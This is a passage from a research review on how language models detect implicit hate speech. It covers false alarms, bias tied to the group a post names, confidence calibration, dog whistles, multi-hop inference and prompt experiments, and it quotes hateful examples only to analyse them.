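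They first tested the effect of offensive words. They took 30,000 harmless comments from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about fifty English-language news sites, and used a small language model to separate those with offensive terms from those without. Then they asked GPT-4o whether each comment was toxic. It wrongly flagged 674 of the 1,381 comments with offensive terms (49%) and 1,589 of the 28,619 without them (5.6%). Comments with offensive terms were about nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but 70% of the false alarms came from comments without such terms, because there were far more of them.

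The number of false alarms also depended heavily on the cut-off score. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate toxicity from 1 to 5, it gave 4,351 of the comments without offensive terms a score of 3 or more, but only 261 a score of 4 or more. A platform could therefore avoid many false alarms by acting only on higher scores, though it would probably miss more toxic comments. Among the eleven models the researchers tested on the same comments, larger models generally raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones of the same kind.

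To see whether topics influenced false alarms, Wang, Yu and colleagues took short harmless comments that a model had flagged and asked the same model to imagine who had probably written each one and in what situation. A separate model turned the comment, the imagined scene and a list of topics into numerical representations of meaning, which the researchers used to measure whether the scene was closer to each topic than the comment was. They repeated this with harmless comments that the model had judged correctly. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, scenes about debates, conspiracies and politics were associated with false alarms far more than scenes about racial groups were.

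That result fits poorly with the simple explanation that racial group names cause most false alarms. It does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because short remarks on news sites differ from tweets by hate-group accounts, and "toxic" covers ordinary rudeness as well as hate. The imagined scenes are also only indirect evidence, because a model may write them without having used anything like them to reach its answer.

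To test cause and effect, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments and changed only the topic and the speaker in the introduction. The neutral version was "In a discussion about something, someone commented".

| Speaker and topic in the introduction | GPT-4, false alarms | GPT-3.5, false alarms | Llama 3.1 8B, false alarms |
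|---|---|---|---|
| Someone, something | 30 | 49 | 278 |
| A colleague, workplace | 37 | 67 | 251 |
| A politician, politics | 43 | 94 | 308 |
| A Democrat, politics | 30 | 68 | 287 |
| A Republican, politics | 38 | 107 | 331 |

A few words of context changed the answers. Naming a Republican in the introduction more than doubled GPT-3.5's false alarms on the same comments, though even this change affected only about 1.2% of them. The choice of model mattered more. Llama raised several times as many false alarms as GPT-4 with every introduction.

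### Swapping the group in a sentence

A more direct test of identity-term bias keeps a sentence fixed and changes only the group it names. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Invoke* with hateful posts from Latent Hatred and two other datasets. They blanked out the group in each post, filled in different groups, and asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B for the probability that each version was implicit hate. For each sentence, they calculated the variance of these probabilities, which is 0 if every group gets the same probability and at most 0.25, when half the groups get 0 and half get 1.

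On Latent Hatred, the average variance for GPT-3.5 was between 0.112 and 0.120, depending on the set-up, which is a typical deviation of about a third of the scale. In one example, a tweet about a group's average IQ scored 0.92 for Black people, 0.95 for Jews and 0.93 for Muslims, but 0.01 for white people. Another tweet in the same set of examples scored 0.22, 0.45, 0.67 and 0.01 for the same groups.

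Some of this variation may be justified. Implicit hate depends on stereotypes readers already know, so changing the group can change what a sentence implies. A remark about average IQ recalls a long-standing racist claim when it is about Black people, and there is no equivalent claim about white people, so a good detector might well score the two versions differently. The variation among the three minorities in the second tweet is harder to justify.

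Ren and colleagues also proposed a correction called FairToT. When the scores for a sentence vary too much, they use a second prompt to instruct the model to judge the wording without regard to the group and to give nearly equal probabilities. The average variance on Latent Hatred then fell to about 0.00007 in most of the set-ups. However, they also instruct the model to add -0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in a repeating pattern. For four groups, that pattern has a variance of 0.000069, exactly the figure they report for each of their five worked examples after correction. The drop therefore shows that the models followed an instruction to make the scores nearly equal. It is not evidence that the new scores are more accurate, because every test post was hateful, the researchers reported no accuracy, and a model that scored every sentence at about 0.5 would have had an equally low variance.

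*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four more recent models, all from Chinese companies and released by September 2026, on both hateful and harmless sentences. It used 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of short test cases written by researchers, and filled each one with seven different groups. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of this apparent bias came from slurs that group members have reclaimed, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On identical templates, GLM's excess false-alarm rate for Black people was 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

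The bias was clearer in the missed posts. On identical templates, Hy4 Preview missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed it 4.4 points more often. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap. These results show that naming a group can make a model too lenient as well as too strict. However, most HateCheck sentences are explicit, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle coded posts.

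### Three ways to read confidence

Errors would do less harm if a model's confidence revealed them. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence score.

One way to measure the model's confidence is to ask it to add a percentage to its answer, such as "Yes, 80%". Another is to run the model several times with different examples or prompt formats and use the share of runs that agree with the majority. If four of five runs answer "hateful", the confidence is 0.8. A third is to use the probability that the model assigned to the answer word when generating it, averaged over the runs if there are several.

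They judged these scores with two main measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for finding errors, and 1 means that every wrong answer ranks below every right one. The second is expected calibration error, or ECE, which measures whether the numbers can be taken at face value. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

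ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Lower is better.

A model can do well on ECE and badly on AUROC. Suppose it is right 73% of the time and reports 73% confidence for every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. GPT-3.5's stated confidence on Latent Hatred came close to this.

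| GPT-3.5 confidence | Latent Hatred, AUROC | Latent Hatred, ECE | ToxiGen, AUROC | ToxiGen, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.58 | 0.054 | 0.79 | 0.144 |
| Agreement between runs | 0.58 | 0.170 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Token probability | 0.67 | 0.151 | 0.96 | 0.045 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE on Latent Hatred and the worst on ToxiGen. According to Zhang and colleagues, this was because each kind of score stayed in roughly the same range however hard the dataset was. Stated confidence was moderate, so it happened to match the model's moderate accuracy on Latent Hatred but was too low for the easy sentences in ToxiGen. Agreement between runs was usually above 0.9, which suited ToxiGen but was far too high for Latent Hatred.

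The prompts may have caused part of this, if the models copied the confidence scores in the examples. The six examples carried made-up confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, averaging 73%, and the models' stated scores on the harder datasets clustered between 70% and 80%. Copying would not explain the results for token probability, which was the best of the three methods at ranking errors but still reached only 0.67 on Latent Hatred.

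Newer models have some of the same problems. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) asked 14 recent models for the probability that each of 56 news-site comments was toxic. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.05 for GPT-5.6-sol to 0.19 for Claude Haiku 4.5, though the individual figures are uncertain with so few comments.

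A model's stated confidence can now separate its correct answers from its errors well, at least on easier material. In Wang and Song's test, it had an AUROC of 0.925 for GLM and 0.904 for DeepSeek. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored only 0.778 and stated a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of its errors. All four models were right on about 95% of these mostly explicit sentences, so the scores are more comparable to GPT-3.5's 0.79 on ToxiGen than to its 0.58 on Latent Hatred.

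### Sending uncertain posts to reviewers

With an AUROC of 0.58 or 0.67, confidence scores would help a moderation team find more of the model's errors, but the team would still miss most of them. GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought made about 323 errors on the 1,200 Latent Hatred posts. Reviewers who checked 240 posts at random would find about 65 of those errors. If they checked the 240 least confident answers instead, they would find about 84 with an AUROC of 0.58 and about 108, a third of the total, with 0.67. The last two figures are rough estimates that assume the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

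A team also needs calibrated scores to set the threshold below which a person reviews a post. Review is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by its cost exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs a tenth as much as an uncaught mistake, a person should review every post with more than a 10% chance of error. On Latent Hatred, most of GPT-3.5's token probabilities were above 0.9. A team that treated these as the chance of being correct would have reviewed only a minority of the posts, although the model was wrong on more than a quarter of all posts.

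Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tried to improve on single scores by training a second, simpler model to predict whether the first one was right. It used the first model's stated confidence, its token probabilities and two extra answers it could give: that the evidence was insufficient, or that the policy did not cover the case. This gave a better trade-off between accuracy and cost than any existing score they tried. They left chain-of-thought out of their main results because it inflated the first model's confidence and worsened its calibration.

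Some teams may want to find posts that people disagree about, rather than posts the model gets wrong. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested ways to find the most disputed quarter of 1,000 posts from a dataset that keeps every annotator's rating. With GPT-5.4-Nano, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 and agreement between repeated runs had one of 0.64. Their own method reached 0.72. It gave the model five roles, such as protecting people from harm or defending free expression, and compared the resulting decisions and reasons.

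Yadav found that the best score depends on whether a team wants to find comments people disagree about or to reduce harmful mistakes. He audited a cheap, unnamed commercial model on 142,658 comments. The model was often highly confident that a sarcastic or coded comment was toxic when human raters were split, and its confidence was no better than chance at finding the comments they disagreed about (AUROC 0.46). Asking the model six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was an insult or a threat, and measuring how undecided its answers were raised the AUROC to 0.75. But the model's ordinary confidence worked better for reducing the expected harm from wrong removals and missed toxic comments. A platform that wants people to settle contested posts and also wants to catch harmful mistakes would therefore need two scores.

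## What a reader must know and infer to recognise implicit hate

When a prompted model misses an implicitly hateful post, it probably either lacks a fact that the post depends on, such as the coded meaning of a phrase, or has every fact it needs but fails to combine them. Researchers have looked for both problems, mostly in models from 2024 or earlier.

### One tweet, step by step

ElSherief and colleagues use the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" as an example of irony. The tweet contains no slur and mentions no minority, but they explain that, when it comes from one particular hate group, it attacks Disney for supposedly hiring only non-citizens or, in effect, only non-white people.

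To see this, a reader must know that Disney's critics accused it of hiring foreigners instead of Americans, and that this group uses "Americans" to mean white Americans.

The reader also has to infer that the horror is ironic, and that the writer wants Disney to hire Americans and is mocking the company for resisting. If "Americans" means white people, the reader must then infer that the complaint is really about race, because the writer thinks non-white workers have jobs that should go to white people.

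Researchers call this multi-hop inference, which means combining two or more facts or steps to reach a conclusion. A reader who misses one step will find a harmless meaning.

| Missing step | What the tweet then seems to mean |
|---|---|
| Critics accused Disney of preferring foreign workers | A puzzling joke about a company and its staff |
| "Americans" means white Americans | An opinion about jobs and immigration policy |
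| The horror is ironic | Sympathy for Disney, or dislike of American workers |
| The complaint is about non-white workers | Criticism of a company, which is not a protected group |

Small error rates add up over several steps. If a model got each of these four steps right 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 66% of the time. A model can also reach the right label by a shortcut, such as flagging any sarcastic tweet about immigration, but it would then flag harmless tweets too.

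The writer's identity also matters, because a trade unionist could post the same words as an ordinary complaint about labour policy. A model prompted with only the tweet cannot distinguish that complaint from implicit hate.

Wang and colleagues warn that a model often invents facts when it reasons about a hidden reference without outside knowledge. They also warn that adding background material to a sarcastic post can obscure the sarcasm with irrelevant detail. Both risks apply to the Disney tweet, because it relies on outside facts and on irony.

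### What BERT missed in 2021

ElSherief and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 hateful posts that their best BERT classifier had labelled harmless, to find what made them difficult. The shares below add up to 109%, so some posts must have had more than one difficulty.

| Difficulty | Share of missed posts | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Framing of a person or group | 25% | The headline "three Muslims convicted", or praise for a Nazi soldier |
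| Relations between parts of a sentence | 19% | "I like him and he's white", where "and" implies "because" |
| Colloquial or idiomatic speech | 17% | "infrastructure is the white man's game" |
| Coded symbols | 15% | #WPWW, which stands for "white pride world wide" |
| Irony | 15% | A mock invitation to children to "replace" white people |
| Commonsense about social norms | 11% | A claim that one group needs another, which implies that the dependent group is inferior |
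| Metaphor | 7% | Comparing people of mixed race to mongrel dogs |

Coded symbols are the clearest case of missing knowledge, since a reader who has never seen #WPWW cannot work out what it stands for. Most other difficulties require at least some inference. For example, a reader who knows what "and" means must still notice when the writer is using it to give a reason.

These figures give the share of missed posts that have each feature, so they do not show which features cause errors. If a feature caused errors, the classifier would miss posts with it more often than posts without it. Irony appears in 15% of the missed posts, yet the classifier missed only 9.3% of the posts in the corpus's irony category, compared with 36.3% of incitement, 29.6% of white grievance and 23.3% of stereotypes.

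Even the low miss rate for irony may be misleading, because ElSherief and colleagues enlarged this category, among others, with posts picked by a classifier, and they acknowledge that such posts may be easier to classify. As a check, they examined 100 harmless posts that a plain BERT had wrongly flagged, and they report a similar distribution of difficulties. This suggests that the difficulties are common throughout the corpus and not specific to missed posts.

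The percentages are weak evidence of how often today's models fail, because BERT is tiny by current standards and much larger models have probably seen explanations of the better-known symbols. But the posts still require the same knowledge and inferences from a reader. A larger model must still recognise that "and" implies "because", and its size alone does not show that it will. Adding facts from two knowledge bases did not improve BERT's performance.

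### Detection falls as posts become less direct

*ImpScore* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that scores how implicit a sentence is. It defines implicitness as the gap between what a sentence literally says and what its writer intends. The gap is small in "You are talking too loudly" and larger in "I'm finding it a bit hard to concentrate" if the speaker means the latter as a complaint about noise.

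The tool first uses a small language model to turn the sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Two learned sets of weights reduce this list to 64 numbers for the literal meaning and 64 for the intended meaning. A third set of weights converts the intended-meaning numbers so that the tool can compare them with the literal ones. The score is the cosine distance between the two lists:

implicitness = 1 − cos(literal, intended).

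The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the score runs from 0 to 2.

The researchers trained the tool on 56,290 pairs of sentences, each with an implicit sentence and an explicit version of it. They also paired each implicit sentence with an unrelated explicit one. In training, the tool receives a penalty of

max(0, 0.5 − (score of implicit sentence − score of explicit sentence)).

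If the implicit sentence scores 1.2 and the explicit one 0.9, the penalty is 0.2, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.5. A second penalty pushes sentences with the same meaning towards similar intended-meaning numbers. No similar penalty ties the literal-meaning numbers to literal meaning, so they may reflect anything that helps the tool rank the sentences.

The tool ranked about 95% of held-out pairs correctly. The researchers also asked ten people to order sentences on everyday topics, such as asking a roommate to move out, from most explicit to most implicit. The tool's average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.73 on one set of questions and 0.80 on the other, within the range of individual participants' scores (0.53 to 1.00).

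Wang, Zhu and colleagues then sorted hateful posts from ToxiGen, DynaHate and a collection they call Adversarial into eight bands by score. They asked GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, without giving examples, whether each post was problematic. They also ran the posts through OpenAI's moderation tool and counted any flag as a detection. On ToxiGen and DynaHate, all three systems detected fewer posts as the score rose, and very few in the highest bands. On Adversarial, detection also fell at first, but GPT-4 Turbo and Llama improved in the top band. The researchers attribute this to the posts in that band being very similar to one another.

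The test included only hateful posts, so it measured recall but not false alarms. The results show that the systems were less likely to flag indirect posts, but not whether they could tell these from equally indirect harmless posts.

The score may also reflect something other than implicitness. About 45% of the training pairs came from Adversarial, with smaller shares from ToxiGen and DynaHate, so the tool was trained on material from all three test sets. GPT-3.5 wrote the explicit versions for those datasets, so the tool may have partly learned to tell messy human posts from tidy machine paraphrases. It may also have learned to use length as a cue, since implicit sentences averaged 110 characters across all the training data and explicit ones 67.

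Wrong labels could also explain some of the decline. Some ToxiGen statements labelled hateful are harmless. If those tend to have high scores, a model that correctly left them unflagged would appear to miss implicit hate.

### Dog whistles as a test of knowledge

The decline could come from missing facts or from failed inferences, and an overall score for implicitness cannot separate the two. Researchers can test for each more directly with dog whistles, expressions that have an ordinary meaning for most people and a coded meaning for a particular audience. They can ask a model for the coded meaning, then check separately whether it recognises the expression in use.

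Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* and asked GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, what the terms meant. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some hinted at a hidden meaning by asking what a term "secretly" means.

| Prompt | Answers that gave the coded meaning |
|---|---|
| No definition or hint | 8.5% |
| Hint only | 29.6% |
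| Definition only | 43.7% |
| Definition and hint | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the coded meaning of 80.3% of the dog whistles in at least one answer, so it had learned far more coded meanings than its answers to the plain question showed. This matters for hate detection because a moderator who has not noticed a dog whistle cannot tell the model which word may be coded.

The model also lacked knowledge of many coded terms, especially informal online ones. It gave the coded meaning in 56% of answers about terms from formal or offline speech, but in 29.4% of answers about informal online terms. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked it to list dog whistles, it produced 69.4% of the formal terms in the glossary and 12.9% of the informal ones.

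They also filled 237 hateful sentence templates with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. Google's Perspective API rated the versions with dog whistles as the least toxic, though the rest of each sentence was the same. A classifier may fail to detect an attack if it cannot tell which group a term refers to.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, tested later models on the language of two extremist forums, the white supremacist site Stormfront and a misogynistic site called Incels. On Incels, for example, "roping" means suicide and "going ER" means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama 3.3 misread both terms in a post.

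The same model could often work out such meanings from context. It correctly defined 44.7% of the Incels terms when given only the term and a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given full instructions and ten posts containing the term. Context could therefore often make up for missing knowledge, and other researchers have tried to supply that knowledge automatically, as in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*. Stormfront's language was harder. The best of seven models had an F1 of 64.4 for Stormfront and 80.0 for Incels when judging whether a word belonged to the forum's in-group language.

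When de Kock and colleagues added example posts to that word-judging task, most models recognised more in-group words but also mistook more ordinary words for in-group ones.

Many dog whistles are everyday words, so a reader who knows the coded meaning must still infer whether it is intended. "Soy" usually refers to a bean, but some people use it to mock liberal men as weak. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 sentences from Reddit and the US Congress, half of them with a dog whistle. The models had to say whether each sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, identify and define it. For comparison, 62 crowd workers did the same tasks but chose terms and definitions from a list.

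| Accuracy, % | Crowd workers | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot | Gemini, zero-shot | Gemini, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a dog whistle present? | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 86.7 |
| Which expression is it? | 49.0 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 75.5 |
| What does it mean? | 47.3 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 66.7 | 73.5 |

Both models did better than the crowd workers at every stage, so the test was hard for people too. The drop between the first two rows shows that the models often answered "yes" correctly without identifying the dog whistle. In many cases, they picked out other provocative language instead.

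GPT-4 did much better when Kruk and colleagues gave it a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences, and asked which sentences used the term in that way. When they kept only the answers that stayed the same over repeated runs, up to 96.2% of the uses it marked as coded were correct, though it missed more coded uses. They then used this method to build a large dataset and checked 400 examples by hand. Of these, 85.3% were correct, or 89.4% if they counted coded uses with a meaning the glossary did not list. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it, as when a member of Congress worried that the war on terror was becoming a war on Islam.

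Most of the difficulty went away once the prompt supplied the word's meaning, which is good evidence that missing knowledge caused many of GPT-4's errors. Some errors remained because the model also had to judge the speaker's attitude.

New dog whistles are even harder to recognise because no glossary lists them. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested whether systems given a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts could find the rest. In the most realistic test, with 7 million tweets, one system used the known terms to retrieve similar posts, then had Llama 3.1 8B list any dog whistles in them. It found 60% of the hidden terms, but less than 1% of its suggestions were correct. A stricter system, which used a hate speech classifier to filter posts before extracting keywords, found only 1.5% of the terms, and 10% of its suggestions were correct.

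The systems missed emoji, ambiguous phrases such as "Federal Reserve", and recent terms such as "jogger", which became a racist code word in 2020 after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man. The test may understate precision, because suggestions that were real dog whistles counted as wrong if they were missing from the reference list. Sasse and colleagues tested only language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so their results do not show how well a frontier model would do.

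### Having the fact and failing to use it

A model can state the relevant fact and still not settle on an answer. *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT three times, in separate chats, whether each post from Latent Hatred was implicitly hateful. One post asked whether "identitarianism" had a better future than the "alt right" label and said that a group called Identity Evropa seemed to be moving that way.

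ChatGPT gave three conflicting answers. In one, it said the answer was unclear, because Identity Evropa was known for promoting white supremacist views but the post itself had no hateful content. In another, it said yes, because the post discussed a white supremacist group and promoted a white-centred future. In the third, it said no, because the post only asked for an opinion on two ideologies.

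ChatGPT described the group as white supremacist in two of its three answers, so a lack of that fact cannot explain the inconsistency. The answers differed on whether asking about the prospects of a racist movement is itself hateful, and knowing more about Identity Evropa would not settle that. The human annotation may not settle it either, because the corpus gives the implied statement as "non-white people are enemies", which goes far beyond what the post says. This one example shows that a model can state the relevant fact and still label a post inconsistently, but it cannot show how common such inconsistency was.

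In *Language is Scary when Over-Analyzed*, Muti, Ruggeri and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,120 Italian Facebook comments and 2,409 English posts, all implicitly misogynistic. They asked for only a label in some prompts, and in others also asked the model to write out the implied assumption, or "warrant". The philosopher Stephen Toulmin used that term for the premise, often unstated, that links a claim to the reasons given for it. In a joke that a woman cannot follow a football match, the warrant might be that women do not understand sport.

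The table gives recall when the prompt included examples.

| Model and task | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, label only | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B, implied assumption and label | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, warrant and label | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B, label only | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B, implied assumption and label | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B, warrant and label | 0.56 | 0.60 |

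Writing out the missing premise helped Mistral and hurt Llama. Llama's English results depend heavily on how refusals are scored. The researchers counted them as "not misogynistic", which gave Llama a recall of 0.62 with the premise written out. Counting them as correct would have raised it to 0.91. Llama never refused on the Italian comments, so refusals cannot explain its lower recall there.

Muti and colleagues also read 150 explanations in each language, from Llama for Italian and from Mistral for English. About a third of the Italian explanations and half of the English ones were right. In the English sample, 37% of the correct labels came with a wrong explanation. The paper reports that every correct label in the Italian sample came with a wrong explanation, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures.

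The error counts help separate missing facts from failed inferences. Of 100 errors in Italian, 17 came from failing to identify a person. For example, one comment compared a singer to Moana Pozzi. Llama failed to identify Pozzi as a porn actress and treated the insult as a remark about singing. Another 42 errors were wrong inferences, and most of the rest involved metaphor, translation or a reversal of the writer's intention. Of 74 errors in English, none came from failing to identify a person, 34 were wrong inferences and 26 were missed sarcasm.

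Inference therefore caused more errors than missing references, though the counts probably exaggerate the difference. Muti and colleagues labelled any error "wrong inference" if it fitted no other category or had no clear cause, and few of the English posts named a person the model might not recognise.

They also looked at posts that Llama labelled correctly at first but mislabelled when asked to explain its reasoning. It often treated a remark about a woman as a general point about people. One comment called a woman an anorexic liar, using the feminine form of the Italian word, and Llama replied that it was not misogynistic because anorexia affects both men and women. Anorexia does affect both, but in focusing on that, Llama overlooked the woman being insulted.

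### Combining facts without writing out the steps

Many of the benchmark prompts asked for a one-word answer, so the models could not write out intermediate steps. Researchers outside hate speech detection have studied whether language models can combine facts without writing out those steps. A typical two-hop question is "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model has to identify the instructor and then recall that person's teacher before it writes anything.

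In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on made-up facts could recall each fact perfectly, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance on questions that required combining two of them. They could succeed when only one of the two facts was made up.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested models on real facts in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, so that models could not rely on that association. The best models combined the facts up to 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year. Larger models tended to do better, and models that wrote out their reasoning did much better than those that did not.

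Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch to see what this skill requires. Their larger set-up had 500 invented people connected by 20 kinds of relation. The models learned two-hop questions from 20,000 training questions, but needed 200,000 for three-hop questions and 2 million for four-hop ones. With enough training questions, they were at least 95% accurate at all three lengths.

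Most of this growth comes from the number of possible combinations rather than the length of the chain. With 20 relations there are 400 two-hop combinations, 8,000 three-hop ones and 160,000 four-hop ones. When Yao and colleagues kept the first two relations the same in every four-hop question, the models learned the task from the original 20,000 questions.

Some newer commercial models can do some of this without special training. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) had models immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. Newer models are not always better at this, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

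These results suggest the hypothesis that a model that has to answer "yes" or "no" at once may fail on posts like the Disney tweet even if it can state each necessary fact when asked. None of these four studies tested hate speech, and there are reasons to doubt that the results carry over. A question about an atomic number has one right answer out of many, whereas a model can often guess a yes-or-no label from the topic or tone of a post. Many stereotypes are also so common online that a model may recall the implied claim without working it out.

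If models struggled mainly with combining premises without writing them out, writing out the missing premise before answering should improve detection. In Muti and colleagues' tests with examples in the prompt, this improved detection for Mistral in both languages but not for Llama on the Italian comments, and refusals did not affect that Llama result.

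## Experiments that change the prompt or add background knowledge

Researchers can test why a model fails by changing its prompt. If a fuller definition of hate speech improves the answers, the task was probably unclear. If a few labelled examples help, the model may have interpreted the posts correctly but used the wrong threshold or answer format. If background facts help, the model probably lacked them. These tests are imperfect because one change can have several effects. A labelled example shows the model what to flag, but it may also explain a code word. A definition that mentions coded language may clarify the task, or it may just make the model flag more posts of every kind.

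### Defining hate speech in the prompt

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* breaks 20 definitions of hate speech into 14 elements and recombines most of these elements into prompts. Thirteen definitions came from the research literature, and the rest from social media policies, official documents and two chatbots. The basic definition covers any content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. Optional parts list those characteristics, describe the harm that may follow, exclude attacks on someone's personality or opinions, or add that hate can be implicit.

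The researchers tested three fairly small models without giving them examples. They used HateCheck and equally large samples of DynaHate and Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of real social media posts. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The prompts for the last two columns differ only in the sentence about implicit hate, which mentions coded language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation.

| Model and dataset | No definition | Definition with list of characteristics | Same, plus implicit hate |
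|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, HateCheck | 84.8 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, DynaHate | 72.1 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 |
| Mistral 7B, HateCheck | 78.6 | 76.9 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, DynaHate | 56.1 | 56.1 | 61.0 |
| Mistral 7B, Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, HateCheck | 72.2 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| FLAN-T5-XL, DynaHate | 61.0 | 63.0 | 63.3 |
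| FLAN-T5-XL, Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 75.0 | 74.9 |

The sentence about implicit hate helped Mistral on all three datasets, hurt Llama on all three and made almost no difference to FLAN-T5. The models' usual errors explain much of this. Llama already flagged too many harmless posts, and definitions made it flag more. Mistral tended to miss hateful posts, so prompting it with the fact that hate can be indirect had more room to improve its results.

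A lower threshold for flagging posts cannot fully explain Mistral's improvement. On HateCheck, a definition with the sentence about implicit hate reduced its error rate from 18.8% to 15.7% on a group of harder hateful posts and from 34.8% to 28.4% on misleading harmless posts. If Mistral had only become more likely to flag posts, it would have made more errors on the harmless ones, so the definition seems to have clarified the task to some extent.

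None of these datasets centres on implicit hate. *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection* (Roy, Harshavardhan and colleagues, 2023) tested three models, all now old, on 2,147 tweets from Latent Hatred. The models labelled each tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. Adding definitions of these labels to the prompt raised macro-F1 from 0.32 to 0.36 for GPT-3.5, from 0.36 to 0.42 for text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, and from 0.63 to 0.66 for FLAN-T5-large.

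Unclear instructions had thus caused some of the errors in all three models, but clarifying the task did not solve most of the problem. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 35% to 41%, while labeling every tweet harmless would have been 62% accurate. GPT-3.5's most common error, with or without a definition, was to label harmless tweets as implicit hate.

### Naming the targeted group

Roy and colleagues also told the models which group each post targeted, and report that this improved performance by a relative 20 to 30% or so on average. On HateXplain, for example, GPT-3.5's macro-F1 rose by a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

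The results for implicit hate were weaker. The researchers left explicitly hateful tweets out of the comparison because Latent Hatred does not record their targets. GPT-3.5 improved by 17%, from 0.52 to 0.61. Text-davinci-003 stayed at 0.68, and FLAN-T5 fell by 9.5%, from 0.63 to 0.57. FLAN-T5's baseline is the same as its score on the three-way task, so the researchers may not have recalculated it for the smaller set of tweets.

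Even GPT-3.5's gain is doubtful evidence, because the target given with each tweet revealed its label. Every implicitly hateful tweet came with the name of a group and every harmless tweet with the word "none", so a program that only checked for that word would have labelled every tweet correctly. A deployed system would not have this information, since working out whether a post attacks anyone is a large part of its job.

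In a fairer version of the test, the models had to name the target themselves. On the three-way task, this raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.32 to 0.35 and text-davinci-003's from 0.36 to 0.47, while FLAN-T5's stayed at 0.63. A platform could use this prompt, and for text-davinci-003 it worked better than a prompt with a definition. Combining definitions with targets or explanations gave little or no further benefit on these tweets.

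Roy and colleagues also gave the models the implied statement that annotators had written for each implicitly hateful tweet. GPT-3.5 rose only to 0.33 and text-davinci-003 to 0.39, and FLAN-T5 fell to 0.54. If the models' main difficulty had been working out what a tweet implies, the statements should have helped greatly.

Two features of the experiment make this result hard to interpret. Explicit and harmless tweets have no implied statement, so the researchers repeated the tweet instead. The prompt therefore presented even harmless tweets as having an implied meaning, which may have made them look suspicious. The models also had to choose between implicit and explicit hate. A model that read a blunt statement about a race's inferiority could reasonably have picked "explicit", which would have counted as an error.

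### Choosing better examples

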